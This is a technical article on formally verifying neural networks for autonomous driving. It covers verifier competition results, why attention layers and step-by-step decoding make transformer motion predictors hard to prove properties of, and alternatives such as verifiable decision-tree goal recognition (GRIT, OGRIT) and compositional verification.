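Networks trained to be verifiable provide the strongest evidence that verification remains difficult. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with recent certified-training methods and tried to verify their robustness on 10,000 test images each, allowing α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, a change of 2/255 means that every colour value can move by up to two of its 255 steps.

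| Images and allowed change | Network | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

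Widening the network, which adds both parameters and neurons, more than doubled the time-outs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. The two standard CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, but the one trained for smaller changes (2/255) timed out about five times as often. This is partly because a verifier can dismiss misclassified images immediately, and the 8/255 network misclassifies many more. Among correctly classified images, the time-out rates are still 7.9% for the 2/255 network and 2.3% for the 8/255 network. The rest of the gap is probably because training for larger changes pushes the network harder towards stable neurons and small weights.

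That ease of verification comes with much lower accuracy. The standard network trained for the larger changes classifies only 57% of images correctly, compared with 84% for the other. A motion predictor trained the same way might be easier to certify because it reacts too little to what other drivers do.

Time-outs can also make it unclear which network is more robust. The standard network at 2/255 is provably robust on 66.04% of images, and the figure would rise to 72.62% if all the timed-out properties hold. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the standard network even though the verifier proved robustness on fewer images.

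The wide network's 1,433 time-outs alone used more than 16 days of computing time without settling anything. Someone certifying a predictor on 10,000 recorded scenes could need a similar amount of computing time, and would have to repeat the work after retraining the network.

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten properties per network, including three that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 properties, Vibecheck settled 33, and no other tool settled more than 20.

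### What "verified a network with millions of parameters" means

A claim like this is usually about a few specific properties, and the input sets can be tiny. One benchmark uses networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that help robots recognise objects indoors. It covers only extremely small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to six even for movements this small. The proofs are valid, but robots routinely move their cameras by more than the proofs cover.

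An instance also counts as settled if the verifier disproves the property by finding a counterexample. On another benchmark, which tests traffic-sign recognition networks with about one to two million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 36 of the 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. At most nine of these properties could have been true, so the verifiers were useful here mainly for showing that the networks were not robust.

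Verification results also depend on how the network was trained. The competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained using bounds computed by CROWN. A predictor trained only for accuracy will probably have looser bounds and more unstable neurons than a network of the same size designed to be verified. Many of the benchmarks also return each year, so most teams can tune their tools to them in advance. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning as a goal for future competitions. A new predictor would not benefit from this preparation.

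The type of property matters even more. Almost all the properties of the large image networks concern local robustness, which is stability around one given input. Global robustness requires stability around every input, so a verifier has to compare pairs of inputs from anywhere in the input space. Athavale and colleagues note that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier tool for their form of global robustness reached only 15. Their own method follows both inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between them. It handles a network with 500 neurons in one layer, another with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. This is a large improvement, but these networks are still tiny compared with VGG16.

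The competition shows that networks with millions of parameters can sometimes be verified. Properties of a motion predictor that large could well be provable, especially if only a few of its inputs vary or all of them vary very little. But proofs that cover every possible approach to the junction are much harder to obtain, even for small networks.

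## Estimating whether a modern motion predictor is within reach

Before running a verifier on a large predictor, an engineer can estimate the chances of success from the predictor's published description. The estimate depends on how many inputs can vary, which operations the network uses, how it generates its output, and how the input set compares with sets that verifiers have handled before. The example here is the smallest predictor in Waymo's 2025 scaling study, which has 900,000 parameters. The larger ones perform the same operations on the same inputs, so any obstacle to verifying the smallest also applies to them.

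### How large current predictors are

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 predictors for that June 2025 study. The largest has 118 million parameters, not counting the layers that turn the inputs into tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents one item, such as a piece of road or a road user. All 84 are transformers with an encoder that processes the scene and a decoder that generates the motion of eight road users step by step. This two-part design follows MotionLM, an earlier Waymo predictor.

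Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, built a similar predictor in four sizes, from 0.8 to 11.6 million parameters. They chose the 5.3-million-parameter version because the largest showed signs of overfitting (learning details of the training data that do not carry over to new scenes).

| | Smallest Waymo predictor | Wang and colleagues' chosen predictor |
|---|---|---|
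| Published | June 2025 | 2025 |
| Parameters | 900,000 | 5.3 million |
| Past it takes in | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Future it predicts | 11 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Road users predicted together | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Futures sampled per scene | 64 | 32 |

The predictors in the Waymo study are small transformers. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a language model trained with the same amount of compute should have about 50 times as many parameters. Even Waymo's largest predictor is smaller than VGG16, the image classifier for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties. Judged by parameters alone, every predictor in the study would be within reach of verification. But predictors will probably grow. In the study, the best number of parameters rose roughly as training compute to the power of 0.63, so ten times the compute calls for about four times the parameters.

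### Step 1: count the inputs that can vary

A predictor that takes in eight past positions, each with two coordinates, for each of eleven road users has 8 × 2 × 11 = 176 inputs, not counting map data. Waymo's predictors have many more inputs and take in the scene as 673 tokens.

Only the inputs that the property allows to vary add to the difficulty. The map, the traffic lights and the tracks of cars far from the junction can usually stay fixed. If only one car's eight positions vary, the number of varying inputs falls from 176 to 16, and halving each input's range gives 65,536 smaller input sets instead of about 10⁵³.

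Some inputs also have to vary together. Waymo's predictors take position and velocity as separate inputs, and a property that lets both vary freely includes tracks whose positions imply 10 metres per second while the velocity input is 12. Such tracks may be worth covering if the two measurements can fail independently. Otherwise they make the proof harder and can produce counterexamples that would never occur.

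The choice of coordinates can undo much of the saving. The predictors in the scaling study describe the whole scene relative to the self-driving car, so moving another car changes only that car's inputs. MotionLM and Wayformer instead describe the scene separately for each road user they predict, relative to that road user's position and heading. If the measured heading of a car is off by 2 degrees, the entire map turns by 2 degrees around it, and a kerb 50 metres away moves by 1.7 metres. A single error therefore changes hundreds of map inputs. To keep the number of free inputs at one, the engineer has to include the rotation in the function being verified, so the verifier must also handle sines and cosines.

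### Step 2: list the operations

The exact methods described earlier require a network made of linear pieces, and attention doesn't meet that requirement. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

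A small calculation shows what this does to bounds. Suppose a token attends to two cars, one 10 metres away and one 20 metres away, and these distances are the values. A single uncertain input x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The query is 1 + x, the key of the nearer car is 1 − x, and the score of the farther car is fixed at 0. The score of the nearer car is therefore

s = (1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x²,

which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the query and the key between 0.5 and 1.5 each, so it bounds their product between 0.25 and 2.25. This range is eight times too wide because it includes cases where the query and the key are both large, and they never are. Well-chosen linear bounds do much better here, with a range of 0.75 to 1.25.

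Softmax gives the nearer car the weight

w = eˢ / (eˢ + 1),

and the farther car gets 1 − w. The output is 10w + 20(1 − w). A verifier that bounds the two weights separately loses the fact that they add up to 1, and the bounds become wider still.

| Method | Weight on the nearer car | Output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.68 to 0.73 | 12.7 to 13.2 m |
| Intervals, with weights that add up to 1 | 0.56 to 0.90 | 11.0 to 14.4 m |
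| Intervals, with each weight bounded separately | 0.56 to 0.90 | 7.5 to 17.8 m |

After a single attention step with one uncertain input, the widest output range is about 20 times the true one. In a real layer the values are uncertain too, so the weighted average multiplies uncertain numbers a second time. The next layer computes both its queries and its keys from the result, so the error enters their product twice.

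Better ways of representing the possible values help, but they require more computation. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely. A more expressive kind of zonotope can, but existing versions need mixed-integer programming to compute the bounds, which takes exponential time and is impractical for large models. They propose a different optimisation technique to avoid this.

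Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by their standard deviation. If a verifier can establish only that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 1, the division could multiply the other errors by anything from 1 to 10.

A verifier can also run out of memory for reasons that have little to do with the number of parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard bound-propagation programs keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. At four bytes each, the weights of the smallest Waymo predictor take up 3.6 megabytes. But if each of the 673 tokens attends to every token, one attention calculation produces 673² = 452,929 scores. With 176 inputs free to vary, storing an upper and a lower linear bound for each score takes about 640 megabytes. A verifier can compute the bounds in batches to save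 memory, but a transformer has many such calculations.

**Step 2 rules out exact verification of Waymo's predictors** because they use attention layers, so reducing the number of parameters would not help. Approximate verifiers are still an option, because α,β-CROWN has bounds for products and softmax and can split their ranges as it splits ReLUs. The remaining checks concern how far such a verifier is likely to get.

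### Step 3: follow how the network generates its output

Waymo's decoder produces 22 output tokens for each of the eight road users, one for every half second of the 11-second forecast. The total of 176 is unrelated to the 176 inputs counted above. Each token is a move chosen from a fixed list, which has 169 entries in Wang and colleagues' predictor. At every step, the decoder assigns a probability to each move, the software draws one at random for each road user, and the chosen moves become inputs to the next step.

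Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so unless the software discards unlikely moves, the predictor can draw any possible sequence of moves, including one that takes a car through a building. The property "no predicted path leaves the road" is therefore false for any such predictor, however well trained. The property has to limit the probability of leaving the road instead. This probability is hard to compute because 22 choices among 169 moves allow about 10⁴⁹ paths for a single road user.

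An engineer can avoid the randomness by verifying the path that takes the most probable move at each step. The verifier has to prove that, at each step, the same move is most probable for every allowed input. If the proof succeeds, small errors disappear because the next step receives the same move whichever allowed input was given. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that discrete moves may limit the build-up of errors in ordinary use for a similar reason. Some drift remains because the moves encode changes in velocity. Two paths with identical moves but starting speeds that differ by 0.1 metres per second end up 1.1 metres apart after 11 seconds.

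When two moves are nearly tied, the verifier has to follow both. If this happened at each of the 22 steps, it would have to check about four million paths for a single road user. Near ties are probably common. Wang and colleagues' chosen predictor picked the correct move 47% of the time on new scenes, which suggests it often spreads probability over several similar moves.

Other step-by-step predictors feed back positions instead of discrete moves. If eₜ is the verifier's error bound after step t, the next bound has the form

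eₜ₊₁ = L·eₜ + c,

where L is the factor by which one step can enlarge an existing error and c is the new looseness that the step adds. Even with c = 0, an initial error of 10 centimetres grows over 22 steps to 0.8 metres if L is 1.1, to 5.5 metres if L is 1.2, and to about 750 metres if L is 1.5. Because L describes the verifier's bounds, it can exceed 1 even when the predictor's real errors shrink from step to step. The proof can then fail although the forecast is stable.

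Running the decoder 22 times is equivalent, for verification, to running a network 22 times as deep with no extra parameters. A predictor that outputs the whole path in one pass avoids this extra depth, so two predictors of equal size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

The software also processes the decoder's output. In Waymo's study, it groups the sampled futures into a few representative ones, and a small change in one future can move it to a different group. A proof about the paths that reach the planner has to cover this grouping as well as the network.

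### Step 4: compare the input set with earlier proofs

The closest published comparison is the competition's benchmark of vision transformers, which classify images by applying attention to patches of the picture. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues describe its two networks, which have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and splits each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, so each layer runs three attention calculations in parallel.

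To make these networks easier to verify, the designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function once training ends. They also trained both networks mainly on images altered by attacks, and added a small penalty for loose interval bounds when training one of them. The resulting networks were 59.78% and 62.21% accurate on a ten-class task.

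Each property allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255. The designers removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple CROWN-like method could prove. They kept 100 of the rest per network and gave verifiers 100 seconds for each. Verifiers would have settled most of the removed images quickly, so the benchmark results understate how well verifiers do on ordinary images.

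In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. A sixth tool, ACT, reported "holds" on all 200, mostly in little more than a second each, but 123 is the safer figure until someone confirms ACT's proofs. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong, and on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers it proved only 35 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. Nearly all the false properties had been removed from this benchmark, so a tool that wrongly reported "holds" would rarely have lost points. ACT also did not enter SoundnessBench, which is designed to catch such errors.

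α,β-CROWN therefore left 38% of the properties unsettled on transformers with about 70,000 parameters, although it had proved every property of the far larger VGG16. The smallest Waymo predictor has about 12 times as many parameters as these transformers, but the difference in tokens is far larger. Attention among 16 patches involves 256 scores per head, and attention among 673 tokens involves more than 450,000.

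The allowed changes are also hard to compare between pictures and car positions. A change of 1/255 in pixel values is invisible in a picture. But if two car positions measured a tenth of a second apart are off by 10 centimetres in opposite directions, the car's apparent speed changes by 2 metres per second. A predictor should react to a real change of that size, so its output may vary a good deal within the input set, and the property may be false.

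#### GPT-2

Two 2026 papers analyse GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, slightly more than Waymo's largest predictor. Both papers certify something much narrower than the behaviour of the whole model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether an attention head inside the model keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when the input changes slightly. The method keeps the product of query and key as a polynomial, which avoids the loss in the two-car example. It also uses the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first token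 always has the largest weight.

The table compares the share of cases certified with the share in which an attack found no counterexample. The second share is an upper limit on what any sound method could certify.

| Question | Model | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token in the first layer's attention | GPT-2 small | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Same top token in the second layer's attention | GPT-2 small | 47.9% | 78.1% |
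| Same top token in the second layer's attention | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| Same predicted next token, among 20 candidates | GPT-2 small | 90% | 90% |

The gap is small in the first layer but large in the second. GPT-2 medium also took about 45 minutes per input, though its input set was half as wide. The next-token result covers the whole network, but the certified share fell from 90% to 40% when all of the roughly 50,000 possible tokens were allowed as alternatives.

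Beyond the first layer, these certificates depend on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues obtained by sampling and enlarged by a safety factor. They call all their results sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and allowed change found no contradiction. But a sampled estimate can still miss the worst case, so the results for later layers and for the next token are strong evidence but not proof. The method can use a guaranteed value instead of the estimate, but on a small synthetic transformer that value was at least 75 times larger.

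The input sets are also tiny. The changes apply to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and by the paper's calibration they are at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. So no certificate for these sets covers a sentence with even one word replaced. This limitation matters less for motion predictors, because coordinates vary continuously and even a very small set contains real measurement errors.

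*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines GPT-2 one layer at a time. Researchers often explain a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, and the paper proves limits on how far the imitation can differ from the original. Verifiers do not yet scale to carrying a set of inputs through the full model, so the paper builds each layer's input set from sampled examples of what reaches that layer. A proof for layer 6 therefore holds for that set, but nobody has proved that the set contains all of the layer's real inputs. The paper also cites ZonoGPT (2026), which works towards verifying large GPT models.

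To connect the layers, Ladner and Althoff suggest choosing an input set for each block and proving that every output of one block lies inside the next block's input set. They have not yet managed this for GPT-2. At layer 6, for example, the set they used was about five times too small to contain everything the preceding layers could produce. Enlarging it would make the proof for that layer harder.

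The same idea could work for a step-by-step motion predictor. An engineer would choose a set of possible scenes for each half second of the forecast and prove that one run of the decoder leads from each set into the next. This replaces one proof about a very deep network with 22 proofs about a shallower one. Because each step starts from a set of known size, the error no longer grows unchecked. The method works only if the sets are large enough to contain the previous step's outputs and small enough to verify, and the attempt on GPT-2 currently fails to meet both conditions together.

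### What remains provable for a predictor of this size

These methods cannot verify Waymo's smallest predictor for every approach to the junction, all eight road users and the full 11 seconds at once. They could realistically prove several narrower claims.

Some properties can be proved from the list of moves alone. Each move changes velocity by a limited amount, so the largest move limits the acceleration of every path the predictor can output. If no move changes the distance covered per half-second step by more than 1 metre in a given direction, no path can accelerate by more than 1/0.5² = 4 metres per second squared in that direction. This proof is exact, takes minutes, and holds whether the network has 900,000 parameters or 118 million. It doesn't rule out a stationary car sliding sideways, because the limit ignores which way the car points.

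A claim about the next half second avoids the rollout because it needs only one run of the decoder. For the car edging out of a driveway, the engineer could fix the rest of the scene, let only two inputs vary, the car's distance and speed, and try to prove that the moves in which it brakes have a total probability of at least 0.1. Some evidence suggests that having few inputs helps with transformers too. Some of the competition's five-input image generators are vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the instances in that benchmark. None of those networks had 673 tokens, so success is plausible but far from certain.

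Attacks can disprove a property for a network of any size, and running them first can avoid a lot of wasted computing. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of ways to encode position, even the best version had an off-road rate of 17.5%, so there is no point in trying to prove that such a predictor keeps cars on the road.

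## Replacing or cutting down the network so that it can be checked

An engineer who needs proofs about every approach to a junction can choose a predictor that is easier to check than a transformer. The engineer can replace the network with decision trees, or keep the network and verify it in pieces.

### How GRIT infers a goal

GRIT, the predictor that Brewitt and colleagues published in 2021, forecasts where a driver is heading, such as a particular junction exit. At Heckstrasse, a car from the west can go straight on or turn left, and GRIT gives each of these goals a probability using Bayes' rule:

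P(G | s) = L(s | G)·P(G) / Σ L(s | G′)·P(G′).

Here, s is the traffic observed so far, and P(G) is how common the goal G is in the training data. The likelihood L(s | G) measures how well the observations fit that goal. The sum runs over all possible goals, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Each likelihood comes from a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions are about features a person can understand: the length of the path to the goal, whether the car is in the correct lane for that goal, the car's speed, acceleration and angle in its lane, and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front and of any oncoming vehicle. There is a separate tree for each combination of a goal and a way of reaching it, such as turning left or going straight on.

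The training algorithm, CART, starts with all the recorded examples and picks the question that best separates cars that went to the goal from cars that did not. It then repeats this on each of the two resulting groups, and so on. Brewitt and colleagues prune questions that add little and allow at most seven in a row, so a tree has at most 2⁷ = 128 end points, or leaves.

Suppose the training data for "straight on" contain 800 examples of cars that went straight on and 800 of cars that turned left, and the resulting tree has three leaves.

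| Leaf | Went straight on | Turned left | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the straight-on lane | 50 | 450 | 0.1 |
| In the lane, angled more than 0.05 radians to the left | 120 | 280 | 0.3 |
| In the lane, not angled that far left | 630 | 70 | 0.9 |

The likelihood is the share of straight-on examples in the leaf, with a small smoothing correction. When one goal is rarer, GRIT weights the examples so that both groups count equally.

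### A proof and a counterexample

Let c mean that the car is in the straight-on lane, and let a be its angle to the left. In logic, the tree is

not c ⇒ L = 0.1,

c and a > 0.05 ⇒ L = 0.3,

c and a ≤ 0.05 ⇒ L = 0.9.

To keep the example small, the tree for turning left has no questions, so its likelihood is always 0.5. Because the two goals are equally common, Bayes' rule becomes P(straight on) = L / (L + 0.5), where L is the likelihood from the tree for going straight on.

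The first property to prove is that any car in the straight-on lane has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on. GRIT uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to search for a violation, which is a case where c is true and P ≤ 0.2. That would require L ≤ 0.125. Only the first leaf has a likelihood that low, and a car reaches it only when c is false. No violation exists, so the property holds for every possible speed, distance and angle.

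A stronger property is that going straight on is always the more probable goal for a car in that lane. A violation now requires c to be true and L ≤ 0.5, which is possible in the second leaf. For example, the solver might return a car in the lane with a = 0.1, whose probability of going straight on is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

The likelihood is constant within each leaf, so the solver has to consider only three cases. Two trees of full depth have at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 combinations of leaves, while the 240-neuron highway network could have up to about 10⁷² regions.

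However, trees do badly on local robustness. In the example, turning the car from 0.049 to 0.051 radians, about a tenth of a degree, cuts the probability of going straight from 0.64 to 0.375. A tree's output can jump like this at any threshold, however small the allowed change in input.

### What Brewitt and colleagues proved

The real trees gave similar results. At Heckstrasse, Brewitt and colleagues proved that turning left is always the most probable goal for a car from the west in the left-turn lane. The matching property for the straight-on lane failed. In the counterexample, the car is stationary with an acceleration of −1 and points less than 2 degrees to the left, and GRIT gives turning left a probability of 0.80. Brewitt and colleagues consider this prediction reasonable, since slowing down and angling left both suggest a turn. But there is also a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead,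 which could explain the braking just as well.

They then proved a weaker property, that a car in the straight-on lane always has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on. The counterexample has a probability of 0.2014, so they could not have proved a bound much higher than 0.2.

GRIT also failed the check that it never becomes less certain as a car gets closer to its goal, if nothing else changes. The solver can combine most feature values freely, so a failure may come from a scene that never occurs in traffic. This does not weaken the proofs, which cover impossible scenes as well as possible ones.

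Z3 checked two broader properties on all 47 trees from the four test locations. The first, that being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers that goal's likelihood, held for 43 trees. The second concerns a stopped car that must cross an oncoming vehicle's lane to reach its goal. The oncoming vehicle gives the car a reason to wait, so its presence should not lower the goal's likelihood. This held for 44 trees. Both properties compare pairs of inputs from anywhere in the input space, which is particularly hard for network verifiers, but Z3 took an average of 65 milliseconds per tree.

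The logical formulas cover fewer cases than the descriptions of the properties in words. The formula for oncoming traffic compares a vehicle exactly 20 metres away with one exactly 100 metres away, so the proof does not cover one at 30 metres. The printed formula for the left-turn lane has the two goals swapped, so it states the version that failed. This is probably a misprint, but it shows that someone has to check the formula as well as the solver's answer.

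### Accuracy and the LSTM

Brewitt and colleagues tested GRIT on recordings from a T-junction, two crossroads and a roundabout. Its strongest competitor was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a track one moment at a time. GRIT was about as accurate as the LSTM at the T-junction and one of the crossroads, and slightly less accurate at the other two. The LSTM may pick up information in the raw track that GRIT's features leave out. They also discarded the tracks of vehicles that reached none of the marked goals, so the comparison excludes drivers who did something those goals did not cover.

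The follow-up paper, *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022), calls a similar LSTM unverifiable because of its large number of parameters. But the stated layer sizes imply only about 70,000 parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as VGG16. The LSTM's operations are a more convincing obstacle, because it multiplies signals together, passes them through smooth functions, and repeats this at every time step.

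### Hidden vehicles and new junctions

GRIT needs people to mark the goals by hand at each location, and its trees work only at the location they were trained for. It also assumes the self-driving car can detect every vehicle nearby. The follow-up system, OGRIT, removes these limits. It finds possible goals by searching the map from the other car's current lane and has one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout. The same trees can be used at many locations, and the paper tests them at 11.

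To handle hidden vehicles, OGRIT adds features that record what the self-driving car cannot see. A tree may use the speed of an oncoming vehicle only after checking that nothing blocks the view of the lane. OGRIT was more accurate than GRIT at all four of GRIT's locations, although GRIT was run without any feature that could be hidden. An LSTM was the most accurate overall. OGRIT takes 26 milliseconds per forecast, which is slower than GRIT's 4.9 but still fast enough for driving.

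The paper reports that two of three attempted proofs succeeded. The first showed that, with two possible goals at a junction, hiding the oncoming lane never makes OGRIT's prediction more certain. The second showed that, in a roundabout, a goal's likelihood is never higher when OGRIT's input identifies it as the fourth exit than when the exit number is hidden. The second proof covers only cars exactly 50 metres from the goal and pointing straight along their lane. The third attempt failed. It sought to prove that OGRIT always rates a stopped car as more likely to turn right when oncoming traffic is hidden than when the road is visibly clear. This is not always true, because the car might be waiting behind another stopped vehicle, which was 8.5 metres ahead in the counterexample.

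To test OGRIT on a dataset it had not been trained on, the researchers cut its trees down to a single feature, the angle to the goal. The LSTM was again more accurate, especially late in the manoeuvre.

The proofs cover the tree but not the ordinary code that computes its features from the map and the tracks. If that code puts a car in the wrong lane, the forecast will be wrong even though the theorem about the tree still holds. If a driver's goal is not on the list, the predictor still spreads its forecast over the listed goals.

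Most importantly, a car's goal does not determine its path. In the Zoox collision, the car edging out of a driveway could have had the same goal whether it stopped or kept going, so no property of its goal would have distinguished the two. The planner needs a prediction of where the car will be in two seconds, and the program that turns a goal into a path would need its own proof.

### Tree-based predictors since GRIT

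*Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has since compared trees with an LSTM on a related task, predicting whether a car will change lanes to the left, to the right or not at all. The best model, LightGBM, adds up the outputs of many trees and was more accurate than a two-layer LSTM. The macro F1 in the table averages a score over the three outcomes, so rare lane changes count as much as staying in lane.

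| Seconds ahead | Straight highway: accuracy | Macro F1 | Ramps: accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 87.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

Beating an LSTM does not show that trees match the leading motion predictors, which are now transformers, and choosing among three manoeuvres is much easier than predicting a path. Shi and colleagues did not attempt any proofs, but they constrained the training so that, for example, more safe gaps in traffic can only raise the probability of a lane change. If the software enforces this constraint on the final probabilities, it guarantees the kind of property that failed for a few of GRIT's trees.

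Adding up the outputs of many trees makes verification harder. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which concerns ground movement in earthquakes, translates a model with 100 trees of depth five into logic for an SMT solver. The model has only 2,380 leaves, but every input reaches one leaf in each tree. With up to 32 leaves per tree, there could be 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Most are impossible because their conditions contradict one another, and the solver can simplify the formula considerably. Still, a small number of parameters does not guarantee easy verification for trees either.

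Other recent work keeps the network and adds outputs or rules that people can read. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that shows its likely destinations on a map. The endpoint of the best of its six paths was off by 1.06 metres on average, slightly better than the three predictors in the paper's comparison. But the network relies on attention, so showing its destinations does not make it easier to verify. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) adds traffic rules, written in probabilistic logic, to existing predictors. This consistently improved predictions on Argoverse 2, but the network inside remains a black box.

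### Verifying only the last layers

An engineer can also keep the network and prove something about part of it. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this for an Audi network that takes camera images as input and outputs the next point the car should drive to. They wanted to prove that its output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

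Write the network as f(x) = t(h(x)), where h is the early layers, t is the last few, and z = h(x) is the list of numbers that passes between them. The verifier ignores h and proves that

for every z in S, t(z) lies in Y.

The last layers were small and piecewise linear, so exact verification was feasible. The difficulty was choosing S. Cheng and colleagues recorded z for training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway and used the lowest and highest value of each neuron as the bounds of S. Bound propagation from all possible images would give a set certain to contain every z, but it would include values that come only from images of pure noise.

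Even this set was often too large, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest differences between the values of neighbouring neurons. This preserves some of the relationships between neurons that are lost when each neuron's range is recorded separately.

There is no formula over pixels for "the road bends to the right", so Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to recognise such bends from z. They restricted the verifier to values of z that this network classified as right bends, and proved that for these values the Audi network never suggests steering far left. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspect that the fault lies in the Audi network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than guessing, probably because the Audi network's last layers no longer contain that information.

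### What is lost when the assumption fails

There is no proof that a new image will give a z inside S, so a monitor has to check this while the car is driving. If the monitor raises no alarm and the second network reports a right-hand bend, the output is not far left.

After an alarm, the proof does not cover the output, so the car needs another safe way to act. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a related monitor that raises an alarm only when the activation pattern did not occur in the recorded data. A forecast that raises an alarm may still be correct, and one that raises no alarm may still be wrong in ways the property does not cover. Enlarging S reduces the number of alarms but makes the proof harder.

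Mistakes by the second network are more dangerous because they raise no alarm. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the second network misses, and state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. This probability can be high even when the network misses many of the bends. If 1% of images show a right-hand bend and the network misses half of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, even though it excludes half of the bends.

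A motion predictor could do without the second network, because its inputs are distances and speeds instead of pixels. For the car edging out of a driveway, ordinary code can check whether the car can still stop by testing v²/(2b) < d. An engineer could record S only from scenes that meet this condition, prove the property for that S, and have the monitor check z whenever the condition holds. The proof would still depend on the monitor, and would be of little use if the monitor raised frequent alarms.

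### Verifying every piece

Compositional verification needs no monitor because it proves that every z the early layers can produce lies in S. Ladner and Althoff have not yet managed to prove this for the layers of GPT-2. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that splits a network into two or more parts and runs an existing verifier on each.

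In the paper's example, the first part of the network passes two numbers to the second. Bound propagation proves limits of ±5 and ±10 on these numbers, but those are too loose to prove the second part's property. Sampling suggests ±2 and ±4, but the first part can exceed these. CoVeNN then tries ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove those limits either, but its attempt yields proven limits of ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to prove the second part's property.

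The tests covered 140 robustness properties of seven image networks, with an hour per property and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 properties using NeuralSAT, which proved 14 alone, and 59 using α,β-CROWN, which proved 11 alone. The largest network had 110 layers, about a million neurons and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties, while each verifier alone ran out of memory or time on all 20.

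The verifiers also failed on all 20 properties of a network with only 39,000 parameters, although α,β-CROWN had proved properties of VGG16, which has 138 million. The smaller network reuses the same weights many times, so it has 86,000 neurons. CoVeNN proved 19 of the 20 properties.

The 110-layer network has almost as many parameters as Waymo's smallest predictor, but it contains no attention. CoVeNN passes only a range for each number from one part of the network to the next, so it can handle any type of layer that the underlying verifier supports. But this loses information about how the numbers depend on each other, which could be a serious weakness for a transformer, where hundreds of tokens pass between layers. CoVeNN also cannot disprove a property, so if it fails to prove one, the answer is "unknown".

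### Extending the proof to the rest of the car

The same reasoning can connect the predictor to the software around it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires each component's guarantee to satisfy the next component's assumption. This could help with GRIT's unproven feature code. If engineers proved that the code identifies the lane correctly and measures a car's angle to within 0.02 radians, then in the three-leaf example any car in the straight-on lane with a true angle of at most 0.03 radians would reach the leaf whose likelihood is 0.9.

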